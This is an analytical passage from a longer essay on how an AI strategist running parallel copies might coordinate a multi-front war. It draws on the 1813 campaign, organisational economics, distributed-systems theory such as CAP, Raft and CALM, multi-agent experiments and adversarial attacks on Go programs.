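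In his 1973 paper Simon argued that when an organisation divides a decision among several units, it ignores some of the links between them, and the ignored links cause trouble for other units. He therefore wanted to divide a problem where the links are weakest, so that each unit could make final decisions on its own part and simple devices could coordinate the rest with little effort. A market price is one such device, because a buyer can respond to it without knowing anything about the seller's affairs.

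Measured by the number of facts, the war of 1813 was nearly decomposable, since most facts mattered on only one front. The depth of the Katzbach, the state of Macdonald's bridges and the morale of his conscripts mattered in Silesia and hardly anywhere else. Only a few matters connected the fronts, chiefly where Ney's corps was, where the Guard was going, and whose supply lines a retreat would expose. An AI could leave each local fact to one thread and share the few connecting facts with all of them, which would take very little attention.

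Failures in those few links caused most of the harm, though, as Macdonald found when he waited 36 hours for Ney's corps. Counting interactions helps estimate how much of the reading can be divided, but it is a poor guide to how much harm a missed link will do. An enemy can also add links. Under the plan agreed at Trachenberg, a French advance on any front was a signal for the allied armies on the other two. The coalition thereby increased the coupling between theatres that were days apart, which a division of labour based on the map would have missed.

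### 1,024 reports in ten minutes

How much time extra readers save depends on how their work is combined. The economist Roy Radner modelled this in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (1993), which treats managers as processors of limited capacity. He judged an organisation by how many processors it uses and by the delay between receiving information and carrying out the decision.

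Suppose 1,024 reports reach headquarters at the same moment, and a reader takes one minute to combine two reports into one of the same length. Each combination reduces the number of reports by one, so producing a single report takes 1,023 combinations, however many readers share the work.

One reader needs 1,023 minutes, or about seventeen hours. With 32 readers, each takes 32 reports and condenses them into one in 31 minutes. The 32 summaries then shrink to 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1 in five more minutes, which makes 36. With 512 readers, every report has a partner in the first minute, and nine more rounds finish the job in ten minutes. Further readers gain nothing. A round can at best halve the number of reports, and ten halvings take 1,024 down to 1. If the number of readers P is a power of two, up to 512,

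time in minutes = 1,024/P − 1 + log₂ P.

If all the summaries go to one chief, who combines them one at a time, the last term becomes P − 1 and the result is very different.

| Readers | Summaries combined in pairs | All summaries go to one chief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 minutes | 1,023 minutes |
| 8 | 130 | 134 |
| 32 | 36 | 62 |
| 128 | 14 | 134 |
| 512 | 10 | 512 |

The right-hand column shows the one-mind bottleneck in its simplest form. Up to 32 readers, extra help saves the chief time. Beyond that, he has so many summaries to combine that the work slows down, and 512 readers under one chief are no faster than two. Napoleon's aides worked this way, all reporting back to him personally. In the faster arrangement, everyone reads raw reports, including the person who ends up with the final summary. With 32 readers, that person spends the first 31 minutes on raw reports like everyone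 else.

Software has a cost advantage as well. Combining the reports in pairs takes 1,023 minutes of work however many workers share it, but a human headquarters has to feed and pay 512 clerks who are idle most of the time. Someone who rents computing by the minute pays for the same 1,023 minutes whether one thread does the work or 512 do. Radner also considered organisations that receive new batches repeatedly. If 1,024 new reports came in every hour, each batch would bring just over seventeen hours of work, so a single reader would fall further behind every hour, and it would take at least eighteen to keep up.

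More reports hardly slow the process if the number of readers grows with them. Combining 2,048 reports with 1,024 readers takes eleven minutes, and ten times the original number of reports would add only four minutes to the original ten. On these assumptions, Gustafson's reply to Amdahl holds up well for a headquarters, because the part that must be done in sequence barely grows.

In a real headquarters, events continue while the readers work. Van Zandt and Radner (1999) modelled this case in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*. They found that a larger organisation can spread risks of different kinds and share information and costs, but that its processing delays crowd out recent information. In the example, a full picture of all the fronts describes the world as it was ten minutes ago. A corps with only 32 reports and sixteen readers can have its smaller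 picture in five minutes.

A five-minute gap matters little. If each combination were an hour-long staff conference, the corps would be acting on news five hours old and headquarters on news ten hours old, and there would be a good case for letting the corps decide some things itself. An AI that combines two reports in a second would reduce the gap to five seconds and remove most of this reason for delegating, though the reports would still take time to travel.

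### A clue divided between two fronts

All of these times rest on the assumption that two reports can be condensed into one without losing anything that matters. This holds exactly for some questions, but not for one like "What is Blücher about to do?" If headquarters wants to know how many men are fit to march, each reader can add two figures and pass on the sum. If it wants to know the strongest enemy corps, each reader can pass on the larger of two. The order of combination makes no difference in either case. As Van Zandt and Radner explain, Radner's model concerns computations of this kind, which mathematicians call associative.

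*The Information Bottleneck Principle in Corporate Hierarchies* (2022) states the general limit. Let L₁ be the information that enters a company, L₂ what the next layer has after processing it, and so on up to L_N. Write I(L₁; L_k) for how much the version at layer k reveals about the original. Since each layer works only from what the layer below passed on,

I(L₁; L₂) ≥ I(L₁; L₃) ≥ … ≥ I(L₁; L_N).

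A layer can preserve or lose the information it receives, but no later layer, however clever, can recover what an earlier one left out. The paper adds that each layer should send the most relevant information that fits within the attention of the managers above. But the sender has to know what is relevant, and for some clues, nobody on a single front can know that.

A prisoner taken in Silesia might mention that his regiment has orders to march on the 26th, and a prisoner taken near Berlin might mention the same date. Regiments always have orders for some date, so neither remark would seem interesting where it was heard. But the matching dates could mean that two allied armies are about to move together.

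Suppose headquarters thinks a joint move is 50% likely and would give both regiments the same date, and that otherwise each date is a random pick from ten possible days. Learning one date leaves the probability at 50%. Learning that both dates match raises it to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 91%. If the reader for Silesia leaves out the date and writes only "one prisoner taken, knew little of value", headquarters stays at 50% and has no sign that anything is missing.

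Condensing in many small steps makes this worse. If the readers group the 1,024 reports by front, half from each, the two dates can be compared only in the tenth and last round. If any given detail survives a combination nine times out of ten, each date gets through the first nine rounds 39% of the time. If the losses are independent, both get through only 15% of the time. Grouping the reports by subject, with all the prisoners' statements together, would let the readers compare the dates much sooner. But they would then have to wait longer to connect a prisoner's remark with the price of boats on the Elbe.

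Simon's own research on offices points to the same weakness. In 1954 he and his colleagues published a study of accounting departments in seven organisations. According to Jonaityte and Warglien, it found that managers used the figures to see how they were doing and which problems to look into. Figures used to find problems direct managers to whatever is out of line, so they would not draw attention to two ordinary dates. In a 1958 study with Dearborn, Simon found that industrial executives noticed the aspects of a situation that concerned their own department. An AI copy ordered to hold Silesia has a similar reason to overlook facts that matter only near Berlin.

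Headquarters can repair some of this by asking questions. *The Information Bottleneck Principle in Corporate Hierarchies* treats feedback from the top down as a necessary part of a hierarchy, and AI threads that keep every original report can answer such questions with very little effort. Simon's automatic filters would also help, since a program could compare the dates in all the reports without anyone having to think of it. Both remedies work only for connections that somebody has foreseen. For the others, the AI is like the economist and the physicist whom Sotala and Valpola described, neither of whom knows to ask for the other's half.

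### One model that reads everything

A single model could read all 1,024 reports itself, without summaries. If each report is a page long, they fit within the capacity that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig gave for leading models, and both dates would be in the same working memory. In this respect, a single reader is clearly better than separate copies that write to one another.

A model that has read every report has not necessarily compared each one with every other, and it still has to notice when reports match. The number of possible connections grows much faster than the text. 1,024 reports form 1,024 × 1,023/2 = 523,776 pairs, and doubling the number of reports roughly quadruples the number of pairs. If a clue is divided among three reports, it could lie in any of more than 178 million combinations.

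More computing power can speed up the comparison as well. Each pair can be checked independently, so the work divides almost perfectly among threads. At a minute per pair, 512 threads would finish in 1,023 minutes, the time one reader needed to condense the reports. Faster threads would make the comparison quick enough for a commander to use, at least for pairs.

The matches would then need checking too. Suppose that 100 of the 1,024 reports mention a date, and that there are ten possible dates. Those 100 reports form 4,950 pairs, of which about 495 would match by chance. The pair that reveals the joint attack would be one of nearly five hundred matches. Comparing every pair would keep the clues that summaries lose, but it would also produce many false ones. By Simon's test, the threads that do the comparing are worth having only if they can also discard most of the matches they find.

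This makes the AI's judgement more important than its number of threads. An experienced officer would ignore most of the 495 matches at a glance, because he knows which regiments could reach one another and which prisoners tend to talk nonsense. A capable model could do the same for every pair. The pessimists have a strong reply to Simon, who was writing about machines that could filter by fixed rules but had very little judgement of their own.

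### Copies that share more than words

Patel's copies would exchange internal representations, the patterns of numbers in which a model holds its working knowledge, instead of written summaries. A representation of the Silesian front could include the prisoner's date along with thousands of other details that a page of prose would leave out.

A richer message loses less, but the inequality above holds for any kind of message, so copies that exchange representations can reduce the losses but cannot recover what a sender leaves out. If a copy sends everything it has, the receiver has as much to go through as a single reader would, and the separate thread saves no attention. If it sends a selection, it has to choose without knowing what the other fronts have found. Copies could still pass on far more per second than any staff officer if representations are much denser than words, because more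 would fit into a message that takes a given time to absorb, though the sender would still have to decide what to include.

With a merged memory like the one Sotala and Valpola proposed, no sender has to choose what to report. But one person can know two facts for years without putting them together, and a merged memory still needs something to call up both facts at the same time out of everything it holds. That is probably an easier problem than the one Sotala and Valpola started from, since a search through one memory can run continuously in the background. Simon's point about timing also applies, because a thread that draws on a shared memory needs to know whether what it finds there is still true.

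### What a headquarters would do with cheap attention

A commander with little attention does best to focus on very few things. *Organization Design for Complex Worlds* (2026) studies a headquarters that must predict what each of its teams will do, on average, to coordinate them, and has a fixed capacity to acquire information. Its best policy is to learn about the most uncertain matters until they are all equally uncertain, and to ignore the rest.

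Suppose a headquarters faces three matters whose uncertainty, measured as variance, is 16, 4 and 1, and each unit of attention cuts a matter's variance to a quarter. With one unit, the headquarters attends to the first matter, lowering its variance to 4. With three units, it spends two on the first and one on the second, lowering both to 1. The third matter gets no attention unless there is a fourth unit.

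With more computing power, an AI could therefore attend to more items on the list, and eventually to all of them if the list is finite. *Organization Design for Complex Worlds* proves that if the list has no end, any finite attention budget covers only finitely many items. A war has few fronts, but the details that might matter on each have no obvious end. An AI commander would overlook far less than Napoleon did, but it would still overlook something that an enemy would have a reason to look for.

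Scarce attention also limits how much freedom the parts of an organisation can have. If one part departs from the plan to suit events, the others have to find out and adjust. When they can keep track of only a few such changes, the organisation does better to choose its most important tasks, let those respond to events, and hold everything else to fixed instructions.

Napoleon's army worked much like this, with most of the initiative in the force he led himself. If attention and communication took fewer resources, more parts could move at once, since each could keep track of the others. An AI with parallel attention might therefore give its forces on each front more freedom than Napoleon gave Macdonald, even though one strategist controlled all of them.

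Economic theory allows for more than one shape of such an organisation. Castanheira and Leppämäki (2023) found that the same kind of technical progress leads firms to add layers of hierarchy when people process little information, as in the nineteenth century, and to remove layers when people already process a lot. AI threads that read thousands of times faster than a clerk would presumably belong in the second case, with one strategist, very few intermediate layers and many threads at the bottom.

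The total size of a hierarchy is also limited. Van Zandt, in *Structure and Returns to Scale of Realtime Hierarchical Resource Allocation*, modelled hierarchies that allocate resources while conditions change. A hierarchy can grow larger if lower offices make some of the decisions, but at some size the accumulated delays make the top office's work worth less than the office costs. Cheap computing lowers both the delay and the cost, so an AI could keep a central office useful across far more fronts than a human staff could. Van Zandt also found that the best hierarchies become smaller when conditions change faster. If both sides had AI, each would make conditions change faster for the other, and some of the gain in size would disappear.

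## Keeping parallel threads consistent with one another

### Two claims on the last reserve

Suppose one copy of an AI strategist commands the army in front of Berlin, another commands the army in Silesia, and a single corps at Dresden is the last reserve for both. The link between the copies fails, and the enemy attacks both armies on the same morning. Each copy orders the corps to join it and stands its ground because it expects help. If the corps obeys the first order to arrive, the other army fights a battle that its commander would otherwise have avoided. If the corps turns back when the second order arrives, it may help neither army. This happened to one of Napoleon's corps on 16 June 1815, when General d'Erlon marched back and forth between the battles of Ligny and Quatre Bras and fought in neither.

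Both copies may have understood their own fronts perfectly, so more attention would not have prevented the clash. Several methods can prevent it, but each has drawbacks.

The copies could ask before they act. Someone, most naturally the corps commander, would record which copy has claimed the corps, and no copy would count on it until that person had confirmed its claim. Asking takes time, and a copy that has lost its link to Dresden can't get confirmation.

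The two copies could divide the reserve in advance, giving half to each front or all of it to one. Neither copy then needs to hear from the other, but troops may sit idle on a quiet front while the other front collapses. Finding the best division is a problem of joint planning.

The two copies could also follow a shared rule, such as sending for the corps only in an emergency. This causes no delay and ties no troops to a quiet front, but it fails when both fronts have an emergency at once, because neither copy can see the other's emergency.

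We can make the comparison exact with a small model in which, on any day, each front has an emergency with probability p, independently of the other. The corps helps only if it reaches a front that has an emergency, and it is useless if both copies send for it.

- If the corps always belongs to one front, it is useful with probability p.
- If each copy sends for it only in an emergency, it is useful when exactly one front has an emergency, which has probability 2p(1 − p).
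- If the copies first exchange one word about whether they have an emergency, and Berlin takes priority when both do, the corps is useful whenever there is any emergency, with probability 1 − (1 − p)².

| Chance of an emergency on each front | Corps belongs to one front | Each copy calls in an emergency | Copies exchange one word first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 19% |
| 20% | 20% | 32% | 36% |
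| 50% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 80% | 80% | 32% | 96% |

Calling in an emergency is better than a fixed assignment as long as p is below one half, and when emergencies are rare it does almost as well as having the copies talk to each other. No other rule that relies only on what each copy sees for itself can beat the better of these two rules. But an enemy can make emergencies coincide, as the coalition tried to do in 1813. If the enemy always attacked both fronts on the same day, calling in an emergency would fail every time, while the fixed assignment would still save one front.

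### The CAP theorem

Computer scientists have studied the same problem in databases that run on many machines. In 2000 Eric Brewer conjectured that such a system cannot combine consistency, availability and partition tolerance (CAP), and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved it two years later. Their paper *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* explains the three properties. *Consistency* means that every answer is one a single central machine could have given. *Availability* means that every request eventually gets an answer. *Partition tolerance* means that the system has to cope with lost messages. So if messages can get lost, a system cannot guarantee both consistency and availability.

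The proof applies almost word for word to the corps at Dresden. The Berlin copy has lost its link to everyone else and needs to know whether the corps is still free. There are two possible cases: the Silesian copy has already claimed it, or nobody has. Every message that would distinguish them is lost, so the Berlin copy has the same information in both cases and must act the same way in both. It would be wrong to treat the corps as free in the first case or as taken in the second, and if it waits for certainty, it may wait forever. A cleverer strategist, or a thousand threads working on the question, would still have only guesses to reason from.

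Gilbert and Lynch add that a very slow message causes the same problem as a lost one. A copy that must answer within an hour cannot tell whether another copy that has gone silent is cut off or just late. *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015) explains that a system that must appear to have one shared record may have to delay its work until the link is repaired. It traces this trade-off back to the 1970s, so designers of AI command systems would face an old and well-understood limit.

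The limit matters less when there is plenty to share. Gilbert and Lynch describe an airline booking system that can work from slightly old figures while most seats are empty, since a few unseen bookings will not overfill the plane. The system needs fresher figures as the plane fills. A strategist with twenty corps in reserve could similarly let each copy draw on them freely and reconcile the record every evening. Sharing the last corps is harder, and commanders tend to be down to it when the fighting is worst and the links are least reliable.

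### Agreement by majority

If a single record-keeper is destroyed, everything stops. Engineers therefore give the record to a group and let the majority decide. Suppose five copies hold the record, and a claim on the reserve counts only when three of them have written it down. Any two groups of three overlap, so the three copies asked to record a second claim will include at least one that has already recorded the first.

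*eAID* (2026) describes Raft, a standard procedure for keeping several machines consistent. One machine acts as leader, receiving all requests and sending them to the others. It treats a request as settled once a majority has replied. If the leader appears to a majority to have failed, they elect another. Each leader's term is numbered so that the machines can recognise out-of-date instructions. A military version would also need numbered terms, since an isolated leader might go on issuing orders after being replaced.

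A group of 2F + 1 machines keeps working after F failures. *An Experimental Evaluation of Machine-to-Machine Coordination Middleware* (2014) gives five as a typical size, which can survive two failures. If a broken link leaves three copies on one side and two on the other, the three can go on committing reserves but the two have to stop, even if the emergency is on their front. With only two copies, as at Berlin and in Silesia, a majority requires both, so a broken link stops both. With a third copy at Dresden, either front could proceed as long as it could reach Dresden.

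A stricter theoretical limit comes from a 1985 proof by Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, which Gilbert and Lynch recount. It shows that no procedure can guarantee that a group ever reaches agreement if messages may take any length of time and even one member may crash. Real systems avoid this problem because their messages usually arrive within some time limit, and agreement is then possible as long as fewer than half of the members have crashed.

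Google's Chubby, a service that other Google programs use to settle which of them may use a shared file, works by majority agreement among a group of machines. These normally sit in one data centre, where links are fast and rarely break. An AI command could likewise keep all the copies that share a reserve in one building. They would agree within moments, but their orders would still have to reach the fronts over wartime links, which fail far more often than those inside a data centre.

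Agreement between threads is slow to reach even in good conditions. *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) reports that leading data stores on multiprocessor machines can spend 90% of their time waiting for coordination. A store built to avoid coordination ran more than a hundred times faster.

### Which decisions need coordination

Hellerstein explains a theorem that separates the tasks that need coordination from those that do not. A task is *monotonic* if new information can add to its results but never force it to withdraw one. Formally, if S and T are sets of inputs and P(S) is what the task concludes from S, then

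if S ⊆ T, then P(S) ⊆ P(T).

Under the CALM theorem (consistency as logical monotonicity), a task can run on many machines without coordination and still give a consistent result if and only if the task is monotonic.

Database deadlock has an equivalent in an 1813 campaign where each army has its own copy of the AI strategist. Suppose Macdonald will not advance until Ney's corps arrives, Ney will not march until the Guard relieves him, and the Guard will not move until Macdonald advances. Each copy can report what its own army is waiting for. Any copy that has all three reports can announce the deadlock at once, because further reports about who is waiting for whom could not change that conclusion.

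Suppose a copy wants to burn a bridge over the Elbe because it thinks no column needs the bridge any more. A single report from a column that still needs it would overturn the decision, so the copy has to make sure it has heard from everybody, which requires coordination.

A strategist's work can be sorted by asking what a late report could overturn.

| Decision | What a late report could change | Coordination |
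|---|---|---|
| Recording that a scout saw an enemy corps at Bautzen at noon | Nothing | Not needed |
| Raising the alarm once scouts have identified 50,000 different men | Nothing, since the count can only rise | Not needed |
| Placing guns that belong to one front | Nothing, if other fronts do not depend on them | Not needed |
| Declaring a road free of the enemy | One sighting overturns it | Needed |
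| Burning a bridge that no column needs | One column that needs it overturns it | Needed |
| Naming the most threatened front | A worse report from elsewhere overturns it | Needed |
| Committing the last reserve | An earlier claim overturns it | Needed |

Most of the reading falls in the upper part of the table, and most decisions that use up a shared resource fall in the lower part. This supports the pessimists about much of a headquarters' work, but not about the reserve.

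Clever design can move some work from the lower part to the upper. Hellerstein's example is an online shop whose machines may receive a customer's clicks in different orders. Instead of removing a deleted item from the basket, the machines can keep one growing list of added items and another of deleted ones, so the sequence in which the clicks arrive makes no difference. A headquarters could list orders and cancellations in the same way, so that a corps that received a cancellation before the order would still know not to march.

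Checkout in an online store is harder to keep consistent across machines than adding items to a cart, because a late click could change the bill. Hellerstein's solution is to send the final purchase with a list of all earlier clicks, so that each machine waits to complete the purchase until it has processed them. Murat could have told in 1806 which of his two contradictory instructions to follow if every order to a corps had listed the earlier orders it replaced.

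Sometimes it is better to skip coordination and make up for any mistakes afterwards. A shop may sell the same last item twice and send the disappointed customer a coupon. An AI commander could do this wherever mistakes do little harm, for instance by letting two copies send cavalry to scout the same village. But if an army stands and fights because it expects a corps that never comes, the commander cannot make up for the mistake afterwards.

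### Identical aims and different facts

Copies of one mind might not need most of this machinery. They want the same thing and reason in the same way, so each might be able to work out what the other would do. Sotala expects copies to co-operate better than people, partly because they would have no conflicting interests.

Radner and the economist Jacob Marschak developed a theory that isolates this case. Radner (2018), in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a *team* as a group of decision-makers who share interests and beliefs but control different actions and may act on different information. Ui (2008), in *Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures*, notes that people in real organisations also have different goals, which Marschak and Radner left out to keep the mathematics manageable. Assuming shared goals may be fair for copies of an AI. Groves and Radner (1972), in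 *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, pictured their managers as computers that an engineer programs for the good of the whole system.

The two copies in the model above are a team with the same aim, rule and abilities. With p at 50%, they still succeed only 50% of the time, when a one-word message from each would have raised this to 75%. The whole loss arises because each sees only its own front. So identical copies do have a coordination problem, though not the part of it that comes from selfishness.

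Groves and Radner found that short messages can recover most of the loss. In their model, a resource manager divides a scarce resource among many enterprises. The manager knows the total supply, and each enterprise knows its own conditions. They compared several arrangements, from no communication to complete knowledge for everyone. In one, the manager announces a price and each enterprise replies with the amount it wants at that price.

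This single exchange did exactly as well as having each enterprise send the manager a full account of its conditions. It did worse than complete knowledge for everyone, but as the number of enterprises grew, the loss became negligible relative to the gain from communicating. These results depend on a particular form for the enterprises' output, though Groves reported approximate versions for other forms. For an AI command, they suggest that a front competing for reserves can report how much it would gain from them instead of describing its whole situation, provided it can judge that gain itself.

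Experiments with language models show that real teams lose more than they have to. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) took problems from law, finance, medicine and software, such as reviewing a merger contract, and identified the smallest set of facts that settled each answer. They gave all the facts to one model, or split them among a team whose members had to talk, shared an aim and had no reason to hide anything. Across eight models, splitting the facts lowered the success rate by an average of 22.9 percentage points. The rate fell by another 19.9 points when the team members had to find their facts in the original documents.

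Park and colleagues also found that extra information can make a team's decisions worse. In a set of tax cases, they added team members who had none of the decisive facts but did have other parts of the documents. The team's final decisions were right 21% of the time, compared with 69% when the researchers deleted these members' messages and had the decision made again. Ui notes that in theory more information never hurts a group with a common goal, because its members can ignore what is useless. But copies that report from quiet fronts could do similar harm if whoever decides cannot tell which reports to disregard.

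Agents running the same model also interfere with each other when they can all change the same work. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* tested teams of up to five agents, all running the same model, on twenty linked programming tasks. Some teams received a fixed division of the work, while others chose their own tasks and discussed them as they went. Agents in the self-organised teams edited the same file at the same time, overwrote each other's finished work, and started tasks before the ones they depended on were done. The median self-organised team had 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for the median team with a fixed division, and took longer than one agent working alone.

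Fixed division also caused delays in these teams, where the average agent waited 2.64 seconds per round for the slowest, compared with 1.42 seconds when agents could pick up unfinished work. The agents could talk throughout, so the experiment measures how badly they used the link, while the CAP theorem concerns what happens without one. Better models or a protocol like Raft may well close much of this gap, but the loss in the two-front model would remain.

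### Five copies that shared one view

Identical networks have co-ordinated very well without messages when they could all see the same things. In April 2019 OpenAI Five became the first AI to beat the reigning world champions at a professional computer game, Dota 2. Two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base, and each player controls one hero.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a design in which each hero had its own copy of one neural network with about 159 million parameters. The copies had the same parameters but separate memories, and an extra input identified the hero each one controlled. Each copy chose an action seven or eight times a second and had no channel for sending messages to the others.

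The copies hardly needed a communication channel, because the game shows every member of a team whatever any of them can see. They also ran the same network, which chose an action based on the situation and the number of the hero it was controlling. Since the copies had almost the same information about the situation, each had in its own network what it needed to work out any teammate's likely action. They had also trained together for ten months, mostly against the latest version of themselves. Their predictions could not be perfect, because each network gave probabilities for its possible actions and the program drew one at random.

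OpenAI Five beat the champions, OG, by two games to nil. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Opponents abandoned 3,140 of those games, but it won 99% of the rest. Of the 3,193 teams that played it, 29 won at least once, for a total of 42 wins.

OpenAI limited the program to 17 of the game's 117 heroes and banned items that let one player control several units. Hand-written rules decided what the heroes bought. Like the version of AlphaStar that played without a camera, the copies received all visible information at once.

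The bigger limit for a strategist is keeping a shared view. The copies in OpenAI Five always had one, so they never faced the choice between consistency and availability that the CAP theorem describes. OpenAI Five shows that f can be good enough for five bodies to act as one when x is the same. For the copies at Berlin and in Silesia, x is different, so each would predict the other from the wrong facts. A shared picture that reached every front at once would replace most of the messages about plans.

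### The price of sameness

The similarity that lets copies predict one another also leads them to make the same mistakes. In a 2025 essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, the US Army captain Theo Lipsky argued that putting one AI model at every level of command would be a new kind of centralisation. Officers who each consulted the model would seem to decide for themselves while drawing on "one mind, but not many minds". American doctrine lets junior leaders make decisions partly to use their ingenuity, which Lipsky thought would disappear if they all took advice from the same model.

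Lipsky drew on Leo Tolstoy, a former artillery officer in the Crimean War, who believed that countless small causes decide battles and that generals see patterns that are not there. Lipsky feared that AI models would also find false patterns, and that officers would trust them over their own eyes because a computer seems impartial. He proposed limiting AI to simple, repetitive staff work and training officers with deliberately faulty models, so that they learn to notice when a model's picture of the battlefield is wrong.

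His worry about invented patterns matters less as models improve, but the argument about sameness does not depend on how good the model is. A copy beside a corps commander can still see the local ground and respond to it, but the army loses a second opinion about what the local facts mean. If Leggiere is right that Napoleon's fixation on Berlin was the central mistake of 1813, a copy of Napoleon beside every marshal would have shared it. Every copy would also have underestimated Bernadotte's army, as Napoleon did.

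Voting among the copies would not help. If five advisers each get a question wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of them is wrong only 5.8% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, the same as one adviser. Raft's majority agreement guarantees that a group settles on one decision, but not that the decision is good.

Different models make more similar mistakes than their separate origins suggest. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random picks among the three wrong options of a four-option question would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had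 built them.

An enemy can look for such shared errors and use them. A clear example comes from Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained to find weaknesses in KataGo, which plays better than any human. The program won more than 97% of its games, although it did not play Go well. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not defend it until it was too late. The trick also worked against other leading Go programs that the attacker had never trained on. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned it and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help.

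Later defences have had limited success. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three: training on positions that showed the trick, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and using a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none held up against a newly trained attacker, and most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring.

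Go has fixed rules, and the attackers could practise against KataGo as often as they liked. An enemy would rarely get so many attempts against an AI commander unless it stole a copy or obtained a similar model. But an enemy that found a weakness could exploit it on every front on the same day, whereas the coalition in 1813 had to work out how to beat several marshals with different habits.

### Making the copies differ

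An AI commander could vary its threads instead of using identical copies. It could give them different instructions, train them on different histories, or run models from different developers. This makes each thread harder for the others to predict, so they need more messages or stricter rules to stay consistent.

Whether identical copies do better than independent ones depends on the task. Suppose two copies each judge a question correctly 60% of the time. If the question is where the enemy will cross a river, only one copy needs to be right. Identical copies succeed 60% of the time, but two copies with independent errors succeed 84% of the time. If the question is which day to attack, and the attack works only if both columns choose the right day, identical copies still succeed 60% of the time and independent ones only 36%.

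The economist Jacques Crémer proved a general result of this kind for teams, which Ui restates. Shared knowledge is better than diversified knowledge if and only if the members' actions are *complements*, meaning that the more one member does, the more the others gain by doing more too. Crémer's theorem is about what members know rather than how they think, but the river and attack examples suggest that something similar holds for judgement.

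An AI command could therefore use varied threads for some jobs and similar threads for others. Threads that look for threats or criticise a plan can be as different as possible, since one good warning is enough and nobody has to reconcile the rest in advance. Threads that move troops together work better if they are alike. But the findings on Go and on language models suggest that real variety is hard to get. A model from another developer may well fall for the same trick, and a copy given new instructions keeps the same knowledge and blind spots.

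## The cost of planning all fronts together

Copies that never contradict one another can still carry out a poor plan. To find a good one, a strategist has to compare what the fronts could do in combination. Critics of central planning usually object that there are too many combinations, but a planner has to check them all only if every front affects every other, which is true of few wars. In those wars, if each front has ten possible actions, two fronts allow 100 combinations, three allow 1,000, and every further front multiplies the number by ten, so checking them all would soon be beyond any computer.

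### Five fronts with ten actions each

Suppose a strategist has five fronts and ten possible actions on each, such as attacking, digging in or falling back behind a river. An *evaluation* is one estimate of how well an action, or a combination of actions, would turn out.

If the fronts are independent, the best plan for the war combines the best action on each front. With five fronts and ten possible actions on each, finding it takes 50 evaluations, and five threads could do ten each.

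Under full coupling, the result on any front depends on what happens on all the others, so the strategist has to evaluate whole plans. There are 10⁵ = 100,000 of them in each round. Any plan can follow any plan from the round before, so a four-round campaign has (10⁵)⁴ = 10²⁰ possible courses. A machine that evaluated a billion of them per second would need more than 3,000 years. The work divides almost perfectly, so Amdahl's law is no obstacle, and a million such machines would finish in 28 hours. With a fifth round, they would need about 300 years.

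If the fronts stand in a line and each affects only its neighbours, the strategist can start at one end and plan one link at a time. For each of the ten actions on front 2, it tries the ten actions on front 1 and writes down the best one. This takes 100 evaluations. The strategist can then forget about front 1, because the list gives the right action there for each action on front 2. It makes the same kind of list for fronts 2 and 3, and so on down the line. The four links take 400 evaluations, and the resulting plan is exactly as good as the one that 100,000 evaluations would have found.

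The fronts might also affect one another only by drawing on the same ten reserve divisions. The strategist estimates what each front would gain from 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10 divisions. For the first two fronts, it then tries every way to split each total from 0 to 10. There is one way to split a total of 0, two ways to split a total of 1, and so on up to eleven ways to split a total of 10, which makes 66 splits. It keeps the best split for each total, treats the two fronts as one, and adds the third front in the same way. Five fronts take four such steps, or 4 × 66 = 264 splits. Solving small versions of a problem and building on the answers is called *dynamic programming*.

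The table adds a ring of fronts, where the two ends of the line also affect each other, and shows what happens as the number of fronts grows.

| How the fronts interact | 5 fronts | 10 fronts | 20 fronts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| Through ten shared reserve divisions | 264 | 594 | 1,254 |
| Each with its neighbours in a line | 400 | 900 | 1,900 |
| Each with its neighbours in a ring | 3,100 | 8,100 | 18,100 |
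| All with all | 100,000 | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁰ |

Adding fronts therefore makes joint planning hopeless only in the last row. A strategist with twenty fronts in a line has less work than one with five fronts that all depend on each other, so the dependence between fronts matters much more than their number.

### Coordination graphs

Computer scientists draw these links as a *coordination graph*, with a dot for each front and a line between any two fronts whose results depend on each other. The method used for the line of fronts works on any such graph. The planner lists the best action on one front for every combination of actions on the fronts still linked to it, then removes that front and repeats the process with another. If the removed front had two neighbours, its list depends on both, so the planner must then treat them as linked.

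If each front has ten possible actions, removing a front with one neighbour from the calculation takes 100 evaluations. Removing one with two neighbours takes 1,000, and one with four takes 100,000. The total depends mainly on the largest group of fronts the planner has to consider at once. Systems that Simon called nearly decomposable have few strong links, so these groups stay small.

In 1813 a planner at Dresden might have drawn the fronts as a star, with the reserve in the centre and four outer fronts that interacted only through it. Planning this star takes 400 evaluations. But Oudinot's retreat from Grossbeeren exposed Macdonald's supply lines, so two of the outer fronts affected each other directly, and one such link raises the number to 1,300. The coalition's agreement to advance wherever Napoleon was absent linked all the fronts, and a planner who took it fully into account would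 have needed close to the number of evaluations in the last row of the table.

The planner can also leave out weak links. If a link can never add more than some amount e to the result, a plan that ignores it is at most e worse than the best plan. Cutting one link of a ring reduces the number of combinations to check from 3,100 to 400, which is worthwhile if e is small, but not if the planner has misjudged which links are weak. The history of the campaign gives reason to worry about that.

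### Pricing the reserve

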